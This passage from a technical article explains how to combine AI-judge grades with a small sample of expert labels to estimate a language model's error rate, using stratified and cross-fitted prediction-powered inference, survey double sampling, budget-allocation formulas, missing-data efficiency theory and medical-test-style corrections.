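The columns add up to the same 30, 10, 16 and 144 as before. If the developer makes a separate estimate for each kind of output and averages the two, the margin falls from 4.4 points to 4.0, which is what about 390 expert labels would give without the judge. Moving some of the labels to the open-ended outputs would reduce the margin further, because the judge leaves more uncertainty there. The best split is about 70 factual and 130 open-ended labels, which raises the effective sample size to about 420.

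*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* develops this method, called StratPPI. Each group of outputs (a stratum) has its own weight and gets a share of the labels proportional to its size times the standard deviation of Y − λJ within it. The developer doesn't know this standard deviation before the experts start labeling, but can guess it from the judge's stated confidence. A bad guess makes the estimate less precise, but the interval stays valid. The paper also proves that stratifying never increases the variance in large samples if each group's share of the labels equals its share of the outputs.

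In the paper's simulations, stratifying neither helped nor hurt when the judge's errors were the same in both groups. When the judge's bias differed between the groups, PPI++ was barely better than using the expert labels alone, while the stratified version did much better. Bias that varies between groups acts like noise when a single estimate covers all of them.

The experiments on real data used ten groups based on the judge's own scores, so they required no knowledge of topics or question types. On summaries from the Seahorse dataset, PPI++ made intervals about 10% narrower than labels alone did, and stratification made them as much as 20% narrower. The reduction rose from 20% to 30% on question answering with sources, and from 25% to 35% on galaxy images. With stratification and the confidence-based division of labels, 300 human ratings of the summaries were as informative as about 600.

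To divide the labels this way, the developer has to choose the groups before the experts start work, so the method doesn't suit labels that already exist. Each group also needs enough labels for its own normal approximation. Merad and colleagues suggest at least 50 per group, which would limit an expert sample of 200 to four groups.

### Several judges

With more than one judge, each can have its own weight. The best weights are close to the coefficients from a regression of the experts' grades on all the judges' grades. The squared correlation in the variance formula then becomes the share of the variance in the experts' grades that this regression explains. *SADA* (Shan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in large samples, such a combination is never worse than the labels alone. If one of the judges is perfect, the estimate benefits even if the researcher doesn't know which one it is.

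The gain from a second judge depends on how much its grades differ from the first judge's. If both judges' grades have a correlation of 0.62 with the experts' and 0.6 with each other, the effective sample size in the running example rises from 320 to about 375. If their correlation with each other is 0.9, the effective sample size rises only to 330.

Real judges share many errors. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) collected verdicts from 32 models on three language-inference tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The models' errors coincided so often that all 32 were worth only about two independent votes. The best judges were often the most redundant. In panels of five or seven, replacing up to two of the top-ranked models with weaker but less similar ones made the errors more diverse and the majority vote slightly more accurate.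 Li and colleagues gave all judges equal weight and did not use PPI. Fitted weights in PPI could extract slightly more information from the same panel, but they cannot remove an error that all the judges make.

Judges also differ in price. The method of Cowen-Breen and colleagues determines which judges to use and how many outputs each should grade within a budget. They used it to estimate how often people preferred one chatbot to another, with 250 human votes and two judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. Among the simpler strategies, using Flash alone was best on a small budget, and using both judges was best on a large one. Using Pro alone was never best, because it cost more and correlated no better with the votes. The new method outperformed all the simpler strategies at every budget. For the mathematical proofs, it used a cascade when the budget was large. A cheaper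 judge graded many proofs, a more expensive one graded fewer to correct the cheaper judge's average, and the true labels corrected the expensive judge.

### Training the judge on the expert labels

The developer can also use the expert labels to improve the judge, for instance by fine-tuning it or by fitting a small model that converts its scores into predicted expert grades. But using the same 200 labels for both training and the correction term would bias the estimate. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) traces this bias to the average over the expert sample, where the predictions are no longer independent of the labels they are compared with. The developer could train on 100 labels and compute the correction from the other 100, but each step would then have only half the data.

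*Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) uses every label both to train the model and to calculate the correction term, through a technique called cross-fitting. The developer divides the 200 outputs into, say, five groups of 40 and trains five versions of the model, each on the 160 labels outside one group. Each version predicts the 40 grades it hasn't seen, and the errors in these predictions make up the correction term. All five versions then grade the pool, and the developer averages their grades.

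*Design-Based Inference with AI Predictions* (2026) proves that a cross-fitted estimate of this kind is exactly unbiased. It also shows that the training does not reduce precision in large samples, provided the versions converge to a stable predictor as the number of labels grows. Under a similar condition, *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) finds that the variance formula for PPI++ still holds, with the average of the five versions in place of a fixed judge. The benefit of training therefore depends on how much it raises the correlation with the experts. An increase from 0.62 to 0.70 would raise the effective sample size in the example from 320 to about 385, although 160 labels may be too few to achieve that increase.

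Cross-fitting doesn't help a developer who rewrites the judge's prompt after reading all 200 expert grades. For it to help, the developer would have to write five prompts, each without seeing the grades in one of the groups.

### Probabilities instead of verdicts

The judge in the running example accepted 154 outputs, and the experts rejected 10 of them. If the judge gave those 10 a 40% probability of being wrong and most of the others 2%, an estimate based only on its verdicts would ignore a useful difference. Two recent papers examine how much precision the probabilities add to the estimate.

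Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B how probable each category was for 3,575 news sentences (fact or opinion), 2,974 online comments (hate speech or not) and 4,271 reports of protests (type of event). They took the most probable category in each answer as the verdict, so the verdict and the probabilities differed only in how much information they kept. They estimated regression coefficients, such as the difference in opinion content between partisan and centrist news outlets, and drew 2,000 samples of human labels for each comparison.

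Probabilities beat verdicts in all nine combinations of model and dataset when human labels were used to correct them, but in only five without the correction. In the version closest to plain PPI, probabilities reduced the typical error by 3.4% to 20.8%. In a second version, which used cross-fitting to learn how to predict the human labels from the model's output, the reduction was only 0.6% to 4.1%.

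The second range is probably the better guide to what the probabilities add. Plain PPI gives verdicts full weight, and in most of the nine cases the result was worse than using the human labels alone. Probabilities are less extreme than verdicts, so using them partly corrects for a weight that is too high, which tuning would do anyway. In the second version, probabilities matched the accuracy of verdicts with about 6% to 12% fewer human labels for the news sentences, 7% to 11% fewer for the protests, and between zero and about 6% fewer for the comments. The gain disappeared, as it should, in a simulation where the probabilities were just the verdicts rewritten as different numbers.

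*Beyond Point Predictions* (Zhang, Zhang and He, 2026) uses the judge's whole distribution over possible ratings. A judge might predict an average of 3 out of 5 for two essays, putting most of its probability on 3 for the first and splitting it between 1 and 5 for the second. The spread of the distribution helps predict expert grades if experts usually give low grades to essays of the second kind, but it doesn't improve an estimate of the mean rating if they give both kinds a 3 on average. The method learns such patterns from the expert labels by three-fold cross-fitting. One fold gives a first estimate of the target, another trains a model to predict each output's contribution to that estimate from the judge's distribution, and the third sets the weight and computes the correction. The folds then swap roles.

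The researchers tested it in three applications. In two of them, GPT-5.4 nano supplied the probabilities, for 10,000 wine reviews rated from 80 to 99 and for 4,386 online requests rated for politeness from 1 to 25. The third used forest types predicted by a conventional classifier. The intervals were shorter than those from PPI++ in all three, and coverage stayed close to 95%. The targets were again regression coefficients. For a plain error rate like the one in the running example, the probability of "wrong" already determines the whole distribution, so its shape adds no information.

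## What had survey statisticians already worked out?

In April 1937, at a conference at the US Department of Agriculture in Washington, the economist Milton Friedman asked the statistician Jerzy Neyman about a survey of family spending. Finding out a family's income was quick, but recording its spending took a long and expensive interview. The survey therefore collected incomes from a very large random sample and spending from a much smaller one. Friedman wanted to know how large each sample should be, given the costs. Neyman knew of no work on the question and published an answer the next year. *Lectures and Conferences on Mathematical Statistics and Probability* (Neyman, 1952) reprints both the exchange and the article.

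An AI judge's grade serves the same purpose as the family's income, since it is cheap to obtain and correlated with what the evaluator wants to know. Over the following decades, survey statisticians worked out the formulas PPI uses for an average, along with a rule for dividing a budget. AI evaluators have mostly not used that rule.

### Double sampling

Neyman called the method double sampling. The researcher measures the cheap variable on a large random sample and sorts the sample into strata by that variable. The researcher then measures the costly variable on a few members of each stratum and averages the results, weighting each stratum by its share of the large sample.

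In the running example, the cheap variable is the judge's verdict, so there are two strata. Counting the expert sample, the judge graded 10,200 outputs and marked 25.9% of them wrong. Experts rejected 65.2% of the outputs that the judge marked wrong and 6.5% of those it accepted:

estimate = 25.9% × 0.652 + 74.1% × 0.065 = 21.7%

PPI++ gave the same figure, because with only two possible verdicts the formulas are algebraically identical.

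Neyman's examples show that the benefit of double sampling depends heavily on the relative cost of the two measurements. In one example, the strata accounted for about a third of the variance of the costly variable, slightly less than the judge's verdicts do in the running example. When the costly measurement was only four times as expensive as the cheap one, double sampling gave a variance nearly 6% higher than spending the whole budget on costly measurements. When it was 40 times as expensive, spending the whole budget on costly measurements gave a variance 46% higher than double sampling. Neyman concluded that nobody can tell which design is better without some knowledge of the population, and suggested a small preliminary survey to get it.

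Sorting a numeric score into classes discards only a little detail. *Note on the double sampling method* (Kono, 1950) calculates the loss for two variables with a joint normal distribution. Eight classes, each one standard deviation wide except for the two at the ends, keep 92% of the reduction in variance that the full score would give.

### The difference and regression estimators

Other estimators use the score directly. *Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* (2026) credits the difference estimator to a 1976 article by Cassel, Särndal and Wretman. The regression estimator sets the score's weight by fitting a straight line, and has its own chapter in Cochran's *Sampling Techniques*, a standard textbook.

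Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, sets their formulas beside those of PPI. In the terms of the running example, they are:

| Weight on the judge | Formula | Name in survey sampling | Name in machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | judge's average in the pool + average of (expert grade − judge grade) in the expert sample | Difference estimator | Plain PPI |
| Fitted | experts' average + weight × (judge's average in the pool − judge's average in the expert sample) | Regression estimator | PPI++ |

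The fitted weight is 0.59 in the regression estimator and 0.58 in PPI++, which allows for the finite size of the pool.

Mozer argues that the literature on PPI has not fully acknowledged its roots in survey statistics, but the original paper was fairly open about them. Angelopoulos and colleagues wrote that their estimator of a mean "is the difference estimator" and that their results generalize tools from survey sampling. They presented their main contribution as the extension to any target that minimizes a convex loss, such as a median or a regression coefficient. They also emphasized that the predictions can come from any model trained on separate data, with no assumptions about its quality. They offered some intervals that don't rely on large samples and others that allow for certain differences between the labeled and unlabeled data. Mozer also counts convenient software among PPI's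 contributions. An error rate is a mean, so a developer who uses PPI only to estimate one is using the difference estimator, which statisticians have studied for about 50 years.

### Predictions fitted to the sample

Survey agencies seldom had a ready-made judge, so they used the sample to fit a model that predicted a variable that was expensive to measure from facts they had about everyone in the population, such as age or region. Statisticians call this approach model-assisted, because the model improves precision but the estimate doesn't depend on the model being correct. *Impact of Frequentist and Bayesian Methods on Survey Sampling Practice* (2011) notes that the usual intervals are valid in large samples whether or not the model is correct. It also describes a 2005 version that fits a flexible curve instead of a straight line. The curve gave more precise estimates when the true relationship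 was not linear, and lost almost no precision when it was.

Fitting the model to the same sample causes the bias that cross-fitting removes in PPI. *Variance estimation for ensemble-based model-assisted survey estimators using U- and V-statistics* (2025) gives the usual justification for ignoring this bias in large samples, which requires the fitted model to behave almost like one chosen in advance. Breidt and Opsomer proved a result of this kind for smooth curves in 2000. *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* (2026) recommends their 2017 review as the comprehensive account of the field. The theory is still incomplete for more complicated models. *Agnostic Model-Assisted Estimation with Machine Learning for Survey Data* (2026) notes that a theory for arbitrary learning methods must account for how reusing the data affects both the estimate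 and its variance.

### Fixed lists and separate groups

Survey statisticians usually estimate the average of a fixed list, such as the households in a country, while PPI papers usually estimate a long-run average. Mozer shows that the estimate is the same but the interval can differ. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and experts grade the answers to 200 chosen at random. With the judge from the running example and plain PPI, the margin is about 4.5 points for the model's error rate on those 1,000 questions and about 5.1 points for its error rate on all questions of that kind. With 10,000 questions, the two margins are almost equal.

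Survey practice also favors separate estimates for separate groups, and Mozer explains that pooling groups can bias comparisons between them. Suppose the judge overstates model A's error rate by 5 percentage points and model B's by 1. A developer who pools the expert labels from both models might subtract 3 points from each error rate. This doesn't change the difference between the models, so model A still looks 4 points worse relative to model B than it should. More expert labels don't help, because they only make the pooled correction more precise. Correcting each model's error rate with expert labels of that model's outputs removes the bias.

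### How to divide a budget

Friedman's question was about money, and the regression estimator has a simple answer to it. Let n′ be the number of outputs the judge grades in total, including the n in the expert sample, and let r² be the squared correlation between judge and expert grades. The variance formula for the best weight then becomes

variance = Var(Y) × [(1 − r²)/n + r²/n′]

The first term comes from the part of the experts' grades that the judge can't predict, and only more expert labels reduce it. The other term comes from the part the judge can predict, and it shrinks as the judge grades more outputs.

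Let an expert label cost c_E and a judge call c_J, and let k = n′/n be the number of judged outputs per label. The total cost is n(c_E + k c_J). Multiplying cost by variance eliminates n:

cost × variance = Var(Y) × [(1 − r²)c_E + r²c_J + k(1 − r²)c_J + r²c_E/k]

Only the last two terms depend on k. One rises with k and the other falls, and because their product is constant, their sum is smallest when they are equal. This gives the best ratio:

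n/n′ = √[(1 − r²)/r² × c_J/c_E]

At that ratio, the cost as a share of what experts alone would cost for the same precision is

[√(1 − r²) + √(r² × c_J/c_E)]²

In the running example r² is 0.38, and the 200 expert labels plus the judge were worth about 320 labels. If each expert label costs $20, the cheapest ways to get that precision are:

| Price of a judge call | Expert labels | Outputs judged | Judged per label | Total cost | Saving |
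|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | 320 | 0 | – | $6,400 | – |
| $0.02 | 203 | 5,030 | 25 | $4,170 | 35% |
| $0.20 | 214 | 1,675 | 7.8 | $4,610 | 28% |
| $2.00 | 248 | 613 | 2.5 | $6,180 | 3.5% |

Even a free judge would save only 38%, so at two cents a call the developer already gets most of the possible saving. At $2 a call, which a judge might cost if it has to run code or read a very long transcript, it saves very little. The saving disappears at about $2.38, or 12% of the price of an expert label. A more accurate judge can justify a higher price. With an r² of 0.70, the limit would be about 29% of the price of an expert label.

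The exact number of judge calls matters little when they are cheap. At two cents a call, the running example's 10,200 judged outputs are about twice the best number, but the design costs only about 1% more than the cheapest one with the same precision. At $2 a call, judging those outputs would cost $20,400, more than three times the cost of using experts alone.

Ecologists have used the same rule to measure vegetation. In *Optimum Allocation in Multivariate Double Sampling for Biomass Estimation* (1982), Ahmed and Bonham applied the variance formula from Cochran's textbook to rangeland in Colorado. Clipping and weighing the plants on a plot cost $5, and estimating their weight by eye cost 50 cents. To get a standard error of at most 10% of the mean for every kind of plant, they needed to clip 99 plots and estimate 672 by eye, which cost $830 in total. By their figures, clipping alone would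 have required about 470 plots and cost about $2,340. The saving was much larger than in the running example because the estimates by eye were very good, with squared correlations of about 0.8 to 0.95 for the plants they reported.

Researchers have recently derived similar rules for AI judges. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives a minimum cost for its own judge-assisted estimate, and it has the same form, the square of a sum of two square roots. The formula leaves out the cost of running the judge on the expert-labeled outputs, but this omission matters only when judge calls are expensive.

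*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) uses the rule to check an existing design. The expert labels' share of the variance should equal their share of the budget. In the running example, at two cents a judge call, the labels account for 99% of the variance but 95% of the spending, so any extra money should go to expert labels. The paper's experiment used GPT-5 in place of experts and GPT-4.1 nano, which is about 16 times cheaper, as the judge. GPT-5 labeled only 5% of the outputs, fewer than the rule recommends, but that was enough to rank the systems with 94% accuracy at a fourteenth of the cost of labeling everything.

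The paper also finds that the best share of expert labels grows with the number of systems under comparison, because the same labels can correct the judge for all of them. But if the judge makes different kinds of errors on different systems, sharing the labels brings back the bias in Mozer's example.

### Planning the number of expert labels

In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) revives double sampling to plan an evaluation before the experts start work. The judge grades every output, and experts grade a random sample of them. Kim's estimator comes from missing-data theory, but for an average with equal sampling rates, its variance formula simplifies to the one above. The evaluator starts from the number of human reviews that would be enough without a judge, then looks for cheaper combinations of human and judge reviews that give the same precision.

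Suppose that number is 200 and r² is 0.70. If the judge grades 2,000 outputs, 65 human reviews are enough. With 100 reviews, the judge needs to grade only about 400 outputs. However many outputs the judge grades, the number of reviews cannot fall below 200 × (1 − 0.70) = 60. With a weak judge, this minimum is so high that extra judge calls save very few reviews. If 100 reviews would be needed without a judge and r² is 0.1, doubling the judged outputs from 200 to 400 lowers the number of reviews from 95 to 92. With an r² of 0.8, it lowers the number from 33 to 25.

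Kim also calculates how many human reviews an evaluator saves by sending more outputs to people where the judge is less reliable, as Neyman did with his strata. The saving is modest unless the judge's reliability varies a great deal. It reaches 12.9% when r² is 0.8 for one type of output and 0.1 for the other, but is just over 2% when the values are 0.6 and 0.3. A bad division can add far more reviews than a good one saves. In an example with 500 outputs of each type and r² values of 0.8 and 0.3, the best plan needs 94 reviews, while one that mostly reviews the type the judge already grades well needs 195.

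Kim describes this as the first principled basis for deciding how many human labels such a study needs. Applying it to AI judges may be new, but Cochran's textbook already contained the variance formula for an average, and Neyman had worked out how to divide the budget among strata.

The main practical difficulty, as Neyman pointed out, is that the evaluator has to know r² in advance. Kim suggests a pilot study and warns that overestimating r² leads to too few human reviews. If the true value in the example were 0.50 instead of 0.70, the 65 reviews and 2,000 judged outputs would give the precision of about 126 reviews instead of 200. The estimate would still be unbiased, but its margin of error would be about 26% wider than planned.

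Such an error is quite possible with a small pilot. If 50 outputs show a correlation of 0.62, as in the running example, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval for r² of roughly 0.2 to 0.6. Kim therefore recommends planning with a deliberately low value, or comparing plans for several plausible values. When judge calls are cheap, a low value leads the developer to collect some unnecessary expert labels, but those labels make the final estimate more precise.

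## Is there a better way to use the same labels?

From 200 expert labels and 10,200 judge grades, PPI++ and the regression estimator both put the error rate at 21.7%, with a margin of about 4.4 points. In the 1990s, biostatisticians studying medical data with missing measurements worked out a limit on how precise an estimate can be. PPI++ already reaches that limit if the judge gives only right-or-wrong verdicts and the developer uses no other information about the outputs, so another formula would not get a smaller margin from the same data. Numeric scores or other facts about each output may allow some improvement.

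### Ungraded outputs as missing data

Every output has an expert grade in principle, even if no expert ever reads it. In the running example, the developer has 200 of these grades and is missing the other 10,000. What the developer can infer about the missing grades from the 200 depends on why they are missing.

Grades are missing completely at random if every output had the same chance of going to the experts. They are missing at random if the chance depended only on things the developer knows about every output, such as the judge's verdict. They are missing not at random if the chance depended on the unknown grade itself, as it probably does when experts see only the outputs that users complained about. In a test on housing prices, Song and colleagues found that every method, including using the labels alone, gave biased estimates in this last case.

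PPI assumes that grades are missing completely at random. Suppose instead that the developer sends the experts a random 5% of the 2,646 outputs the judge marked wrong and 1% of the 7,554 it accepted. The experts reject 86 of the 132 flagged outputs and 5 of the 76 accepted ones, about the same rates as before. That makes 91 of 208, or 44%, which is far too high because the sample contains so many flagged outputs. Inverse-probability weighting solves this by letting each flagged output count for 1/0.05 = 20 outputs and each accepted one for 100:

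(86 × 20 + 5 × 100) / 10,200 = 21.8%

### Predictions plus weighted errors

In 1994, Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao published a more precise version, the augmented inverse-probability-weighted estimator. Their paper was about missing explanatory variables, but as *Predictions as Surrogates* explains, the theory applies directly to missing outcomes. The developer predicts the expert grade of every output, then uses the labeled outputs to correct the predictions:

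estimate = average over all outputs of [prediction + (R/π) × (expert grade − prediction)]

R is 1 if the experts graded the output and 0 if they didn't, and π is the probability that they would grade it. Every output contributes its prediction. A graded output also contributes the error of that prediction, multiplied by 1/π because each graded output represents 1/π outputs.

An output that the experts would call wrong has a grade of 1. The experts grade 200 of 10,200 outputs, or one in 51. If the prediction is 0.065, the output contributes 0.065 in 50 cases out of 51 and 0.065 + 51 × 0.935 = 47.75 in the other, for an average of exactly 1. If the prediction is 0.9, it contributes 0.9 or 6.0, and the average is still 1. The prediction cancels because R/π is 1 on average, so a better prediction reduces the scatter without changing the average. This works for any prediction made without the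 output's own label, as long as the developer knows π and π is above zero for every output.

Sometimes nobody knows the probabilities, for example because support staff chose which outputs to send to the experts. The developer then has to estimate π as well. For outputs of a given kind, the resulting bias is

(true π / estimated π − 1) × (experts' average grade − prediction)

If the true probability is 5% but is estimated as 4%, and the prediction is 4 points too low, the bias is 0.25 × 4 = 1 point. Because the two errors multiply, the bias disappears if either the probabilities or the predictions are right. Statisticians call such an estimator doubly robust.

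The sample of 208 shows this property. Suppose the developer forgets that flagged outputs had a higher chance of selection and treats all the probabilities as equal:

| Prediction | Equal probabilities (wrong) | True probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdict, as 0 or 1 | 6.2% | 21.8% |
| Experts' error rate for each verdict | 21.8% | 21.8% |

The estimate fails only when the predictions are poor and the labeling probabilities are also wrong. That combination is plain PPI. Song and colleagues point out that plain PPI is not doubly robust because it uses the same labeling probability for every output. A developer who draws the expert sample at random knows the probabilities and doesn't need protection against getting them wrong.

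### The smallest possible variance

When every output has the same chance of a label, the variance of the augmented estimator is

[Var(Y) + (1/π − 1) × average squared error of the predictions] / number of outputs

Here Y is again the expert's grade. The first term would remain even if the experts graded everything. The second is the price of the missing grades, and in the running example its multiplier is 50. The choice of predictions affects only their squared error:

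| Prediction of the expert's grade | Average squared error | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% for every output (experts alone) | 0.160 | 5.5 |
| Judge's verdict, as 0 or 1 (plain PPI) | 0.130 | 5.0 |
| 65.2% if flagged, 6.5% if accepted | 0.099 | 4.4 |
| Separate rates for factual and open-ended outputs | 0.080 | 4.0 |

(Plain PPI had a margin of 5.1 earlier because it averaged the judge's grades over the pool alone, without the expert sample.)

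The best prediction of an output's expert grade is the average expert grade of all outputs that match it on everything the developer knows without asking an expert, because the average minimizes the squared error.

Efficiency theory shows that no other kind of formula is more precise than the augmented estimator with these predictions. In large samples, the error of almost any standard estimate is an average of contributions, one from each output. The rule that gives these contributions is the estimate's influence function, and the less they vary, the more precise the estimate. Many influence functions give the right answer no matter how the judge's grades relate to the experts'. The one with the lowest variance is the efficient influence function, and its variance divided by the number of outputs is the semiparametric variance bound. "Semiparametric" means that the theory doesn't assume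 a particular form, such as a straight line, for the relationship between the grades. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) derive the efficient influence function for AI judges in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, and it is the formula above with the best prediction filled in.

### Why two verdicts leave nothing to improve

Chen and colleagues describe the PPI methods as different approximations of the best prediction. Plain PPI uses the judge's grade itself, and PPI++ multiplies it by a weight. Recalibrated PPI (RePPI), from *Predictions as Surrogates*, fits a flexible curve to the expert labels.

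If the judge gives only two verdicts, "wrong" or "acceptable", the best prediction takes just two values. A straight line fits any two values perfectly, so a curve would not improve PPI++. In the running example, the prediction is 65.2% for flagged outputs and 6.5% for the rest. Its average over all 10,200 outputs is 21.7%, the same estimate that double sampling and PPI++ gave. The correction for prediction errors is zero because both rates are averages over the same 200 labels used to compute it. Among the 46 flagged outputs with labels, the prediction is 34.8 percentage points too low for 30 and 65.2 points too high for 16, and these errors cancel. This developer needs more expert labels, a better judge or other information about the outputs to get a smaller margin of error.

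Chen and colleagues compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They kept a random 10% of the votes, 41 to 49 per pair of models, and repeated this 1,000 times. The 90% intervals for the win rate were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with both PPI++ and the efficient estimator, and 35 to 44 points wide with plain PPI. With that many votes and no judge, the usual formula gives intervals 24 to 26 points wide, so these two judges don't seem to have helped.

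### When a fitted curve helps

Numeric scores leave more room for improvement. Suppose a judge gives equal numbers of outputs the scores 1, 2 and 3, and the experts' scores vary around an average for each group with a standard deviation of 1. The experts' averages for the first two groups are 1 and 2. If their average for the third is 3, the judge's score is already the best prediction. If it is 9, the step from the second group to the third is seven times as large as the step from the first to the second, and no single weight suits both. For a very large pool, the formulas in *Predictions as Surrogates* give these variances, multiplied by the number of labels:

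| Experts' average for the third group | Experts alone | Plain PPI | PPI++ | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 13.7 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

In the last row, a fitted curve needs a third as many expert labels as PPI++ for the same precision. The methods ranked in the same order in simulations by Chen and colleagues with the same three groups, and all the corrected methods had about the right coverage.

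The gains on real data are smaller. One test in *Predictions as Surrogates* estimated how wine ratings change with price. GPT-5.4 nano read the reviews and sorted the wines into five classes from "very bad" to "very good", while the human tasters had used a scale from 80 to 100. Most reviews were favorable, so the model's classes bunched at the top. To reach one interval width, the researchers needed 2,151 human ratings without the model, 2,110 with PPI++ and 1,725 with a fitted curve. Across four widths, the curve needed 18% to 22% fewer labels than PPI++.

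Facts that the judge doesn't use can also improve the predictions, as the type of question does in the running example. *Predictions as Surrogates* tested this on chest X-rays, with a classifier that used only the image. Adding the camera position and the patient's age and sex to the prediction reduced the number of labels needed by 4% to 6% compared with PPI++. The reduction was similar for online news comments. The classifier there had learned to recognize toxic language from Wikipedia discussions, and the curve adjusted its scores to suit news comments.

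The variance bound depends on what the developer counts as known. The developer has the full text of every output, and a judge's verdict only summarizes that text, so in theory predicting the expert's grade from the text would work at least as well as predicting it from the verdict. But 200 labels are too few to learn how experts would grade any possible text. A pre-trained judge is useful because it has learned much of this from other data.

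A curve also has to be learned from the expert labels. RePPI fits it on one third of them at a time and then multiplies it by a tuned weight, so that in large samples even a badly fitted curve does no harm. The tests all used at least 1,000 labels. With 200, each curve would depend on about 67, and a straight line or a few separate error rates would probably be safer. In small samples, tuning even a single weight can make the estimate worse. Song and colleagues cite a 2025 result that, for normally distributed grades, PPI++ beats the labels alone only if the correlation between judge and experts is above 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of labels. The poor judge from the earlier example has a correlation of 0.20, so it would help only with more than about 27 labels.

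### The dispute over PPI

Gronsbell, Gao and colleagues (2024) show in *Another look at statistical inference with machine learning-imputed data* that PPI is an augmented inverse-probability-weighted estimator that usually doesn't use the best prediction. It is therefore generally inefficient and can be less precise than using the labels alone. They also trace closely related methods to 1962, when the economist Arnold Zellner proposed estimating several related regressions together.

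Their preferred alternative is a method that Yi-Hau Chen and Hung Chen published in 2000 for double sampling. The researcher runs the same regression on the true outcomes in the labeled sample, on the predictions in that sample, and on the predictions for everyone. The difference between the last two results shows how unusual the labeled sample is. The researcher subtracts a weighted version of this difference from the first result. The method sets the weights so that, in large samples, the final estimate is at least as precise as one based on the labels alone.

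Gronsbell and colleagues applied it to abdominal fat in 5,397 South Asian participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study. Only 288 had had the expensive scan that measures this fat. A model trained on White British participants predicted the measurement for the rest, and the researchers estimated how fat varied with age, sex and body mass index. With a weak prediction model, plain PPI gave standard errors at least 35% larger than the 288 scans alone did. For body mass index, the older method reduced the standard error by 22%, and a version of PPI with a full set of tuned weights reduced it by 13%. With a stronger model, all three methods gave smaller standard errors than the scans alone, and the older one was still the most precise.

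The criticism of plain PPI's efficiency is correct, but PPI's inventors addressed it in 2023 with PPI++. For estimating an average, the method from 2000 has the same form as PPI++, so the choice between them matters only for targets with several parts, such as regression coefficients. Even then, Gronsbell and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't always the most precise and that its larger set of weights can be unstable when there are few labels.

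The two sides disagree less about PPI's novelty than the dispute suggests. Tijana Zrnic, one of PPI's inventors, also co-wrote *Predictions as Surrogates*, which credits its core idea to the papers from 1994 and 2000 and says its proof of the best prediction is almost the same as the 1994 one. It argues that the source of the predictions has changed. Earlier researchers had to collect a cheap substitute measurement for each case, and some of those measurements could be missing too, whereas a pre-trained model can very cheaply produce a prediction for any text or image. Song and colleagues also treat PPI as a special case of the older theory, but see it as a general recipe that researchers can adapt to different problems. PPI's best-known guarantee, valid intervals with no assumptions about the model, also follows from the older theory, because known labeling probabilities make the estimate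 unbiased for any prediction.

### Design-based supervised learning

Social scientists have their own method, design-based supervised learning, which uses the augmented estimator more directly. Egami, Hinck and colleagues introduced it in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, the same year as PPI. Experts label a random sample with known probabilities, which may differ between documents. A cross-fitted model then predicts the expert label from the language model's label and other known facts. Each document gets a corrected label, equal to the prediction plus (R/π) times the prediction's error, and the researcher runs the planned analysis on the corrected labels as if experts had supplied them. Individual corrected labels can look absurd, like the 47.75 in the earlier example, but they are right on average.

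In *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025), Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues compared this method with PPI on four text datasets, including product reviews, biographies and German social media posts. BERT (a small language model from 2018), Phi-4, DeepSeek v3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the model labels. In every test, they estimated a logistic regression with four explanatory variables and measured how far each method's coefficients were from those based on expert labels for every document. They used at least 200 expert labels because both methods became unstable below that number.

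Averaged over datasets and models, both methods beat the expert labels alone in most comparisons, and design-based supervised learning was usually more accurate than PPI. But on a dataset about misinformation, design-based supervised learning did worse than both PPI and the expert labels alone at every sample size. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues ruled out some technical causes and found that agreement between the models and the experts didn't predict the failure. They suspect it was caused by the instability that often affects weighted estimators. Another possible reason is that the method has no tuned weight to reduce the effect of poor predictions. The benchmark covers only four datasets and one type of regression, which is too few to tell how common such failures are.

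*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) interprets the benchmark as evidence that the method is often more efficient than PPI, though not in every setting. It chooses the method mainly because its own analysts set the labeling probabilities, and it doesn't claim that PPI would be inappropriate. The choice hardly affects the error rate in the running example. With a simple random sample and only the judge's verdict as a predictor, design-based supervised learning also estimates the two rates of 65.2% and 6.5%, and it gives the same 21.7% apart from small differences due to cross-fitting.

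## Should an AI judge be treated like a medical test?

Epidemiologists often estimate how common a disease is from a test that makes mistakes. They measure how often the test detects the disease in people who have it and how often it gives a false alarm in people who don't, then use these two rates to correct the share of positive results. A developer can treat an AI judge as a test for wrong outputs and correct its results in the same way. In the running example, this correction is less precise than PPI and even less precise than the 200 expert labels alone. But unlike PPI, it assumes that the judge's detection and false alarm rates stay the same. If they do, old expert labels can still correct the judge's results after the model's error rate has changed.

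### From flags to errors

The sensitivity of a medical test is the share of sick people it detects, and its specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. For an AI judge, wrong outputs correspond to sick people and acceptable outputs to healthy ones. The judge in the running example flagged 30 of the 40 outputs that the experts called wrong, so its sensitivity is 75%. It accepted 144 of the 160 they called acceptable, so its specificity is 90%.

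The judge's flags are a mixture of real errors and false alarms:

flag rate = error rate × sensitivity + (1 − error rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the error rate gives

error rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

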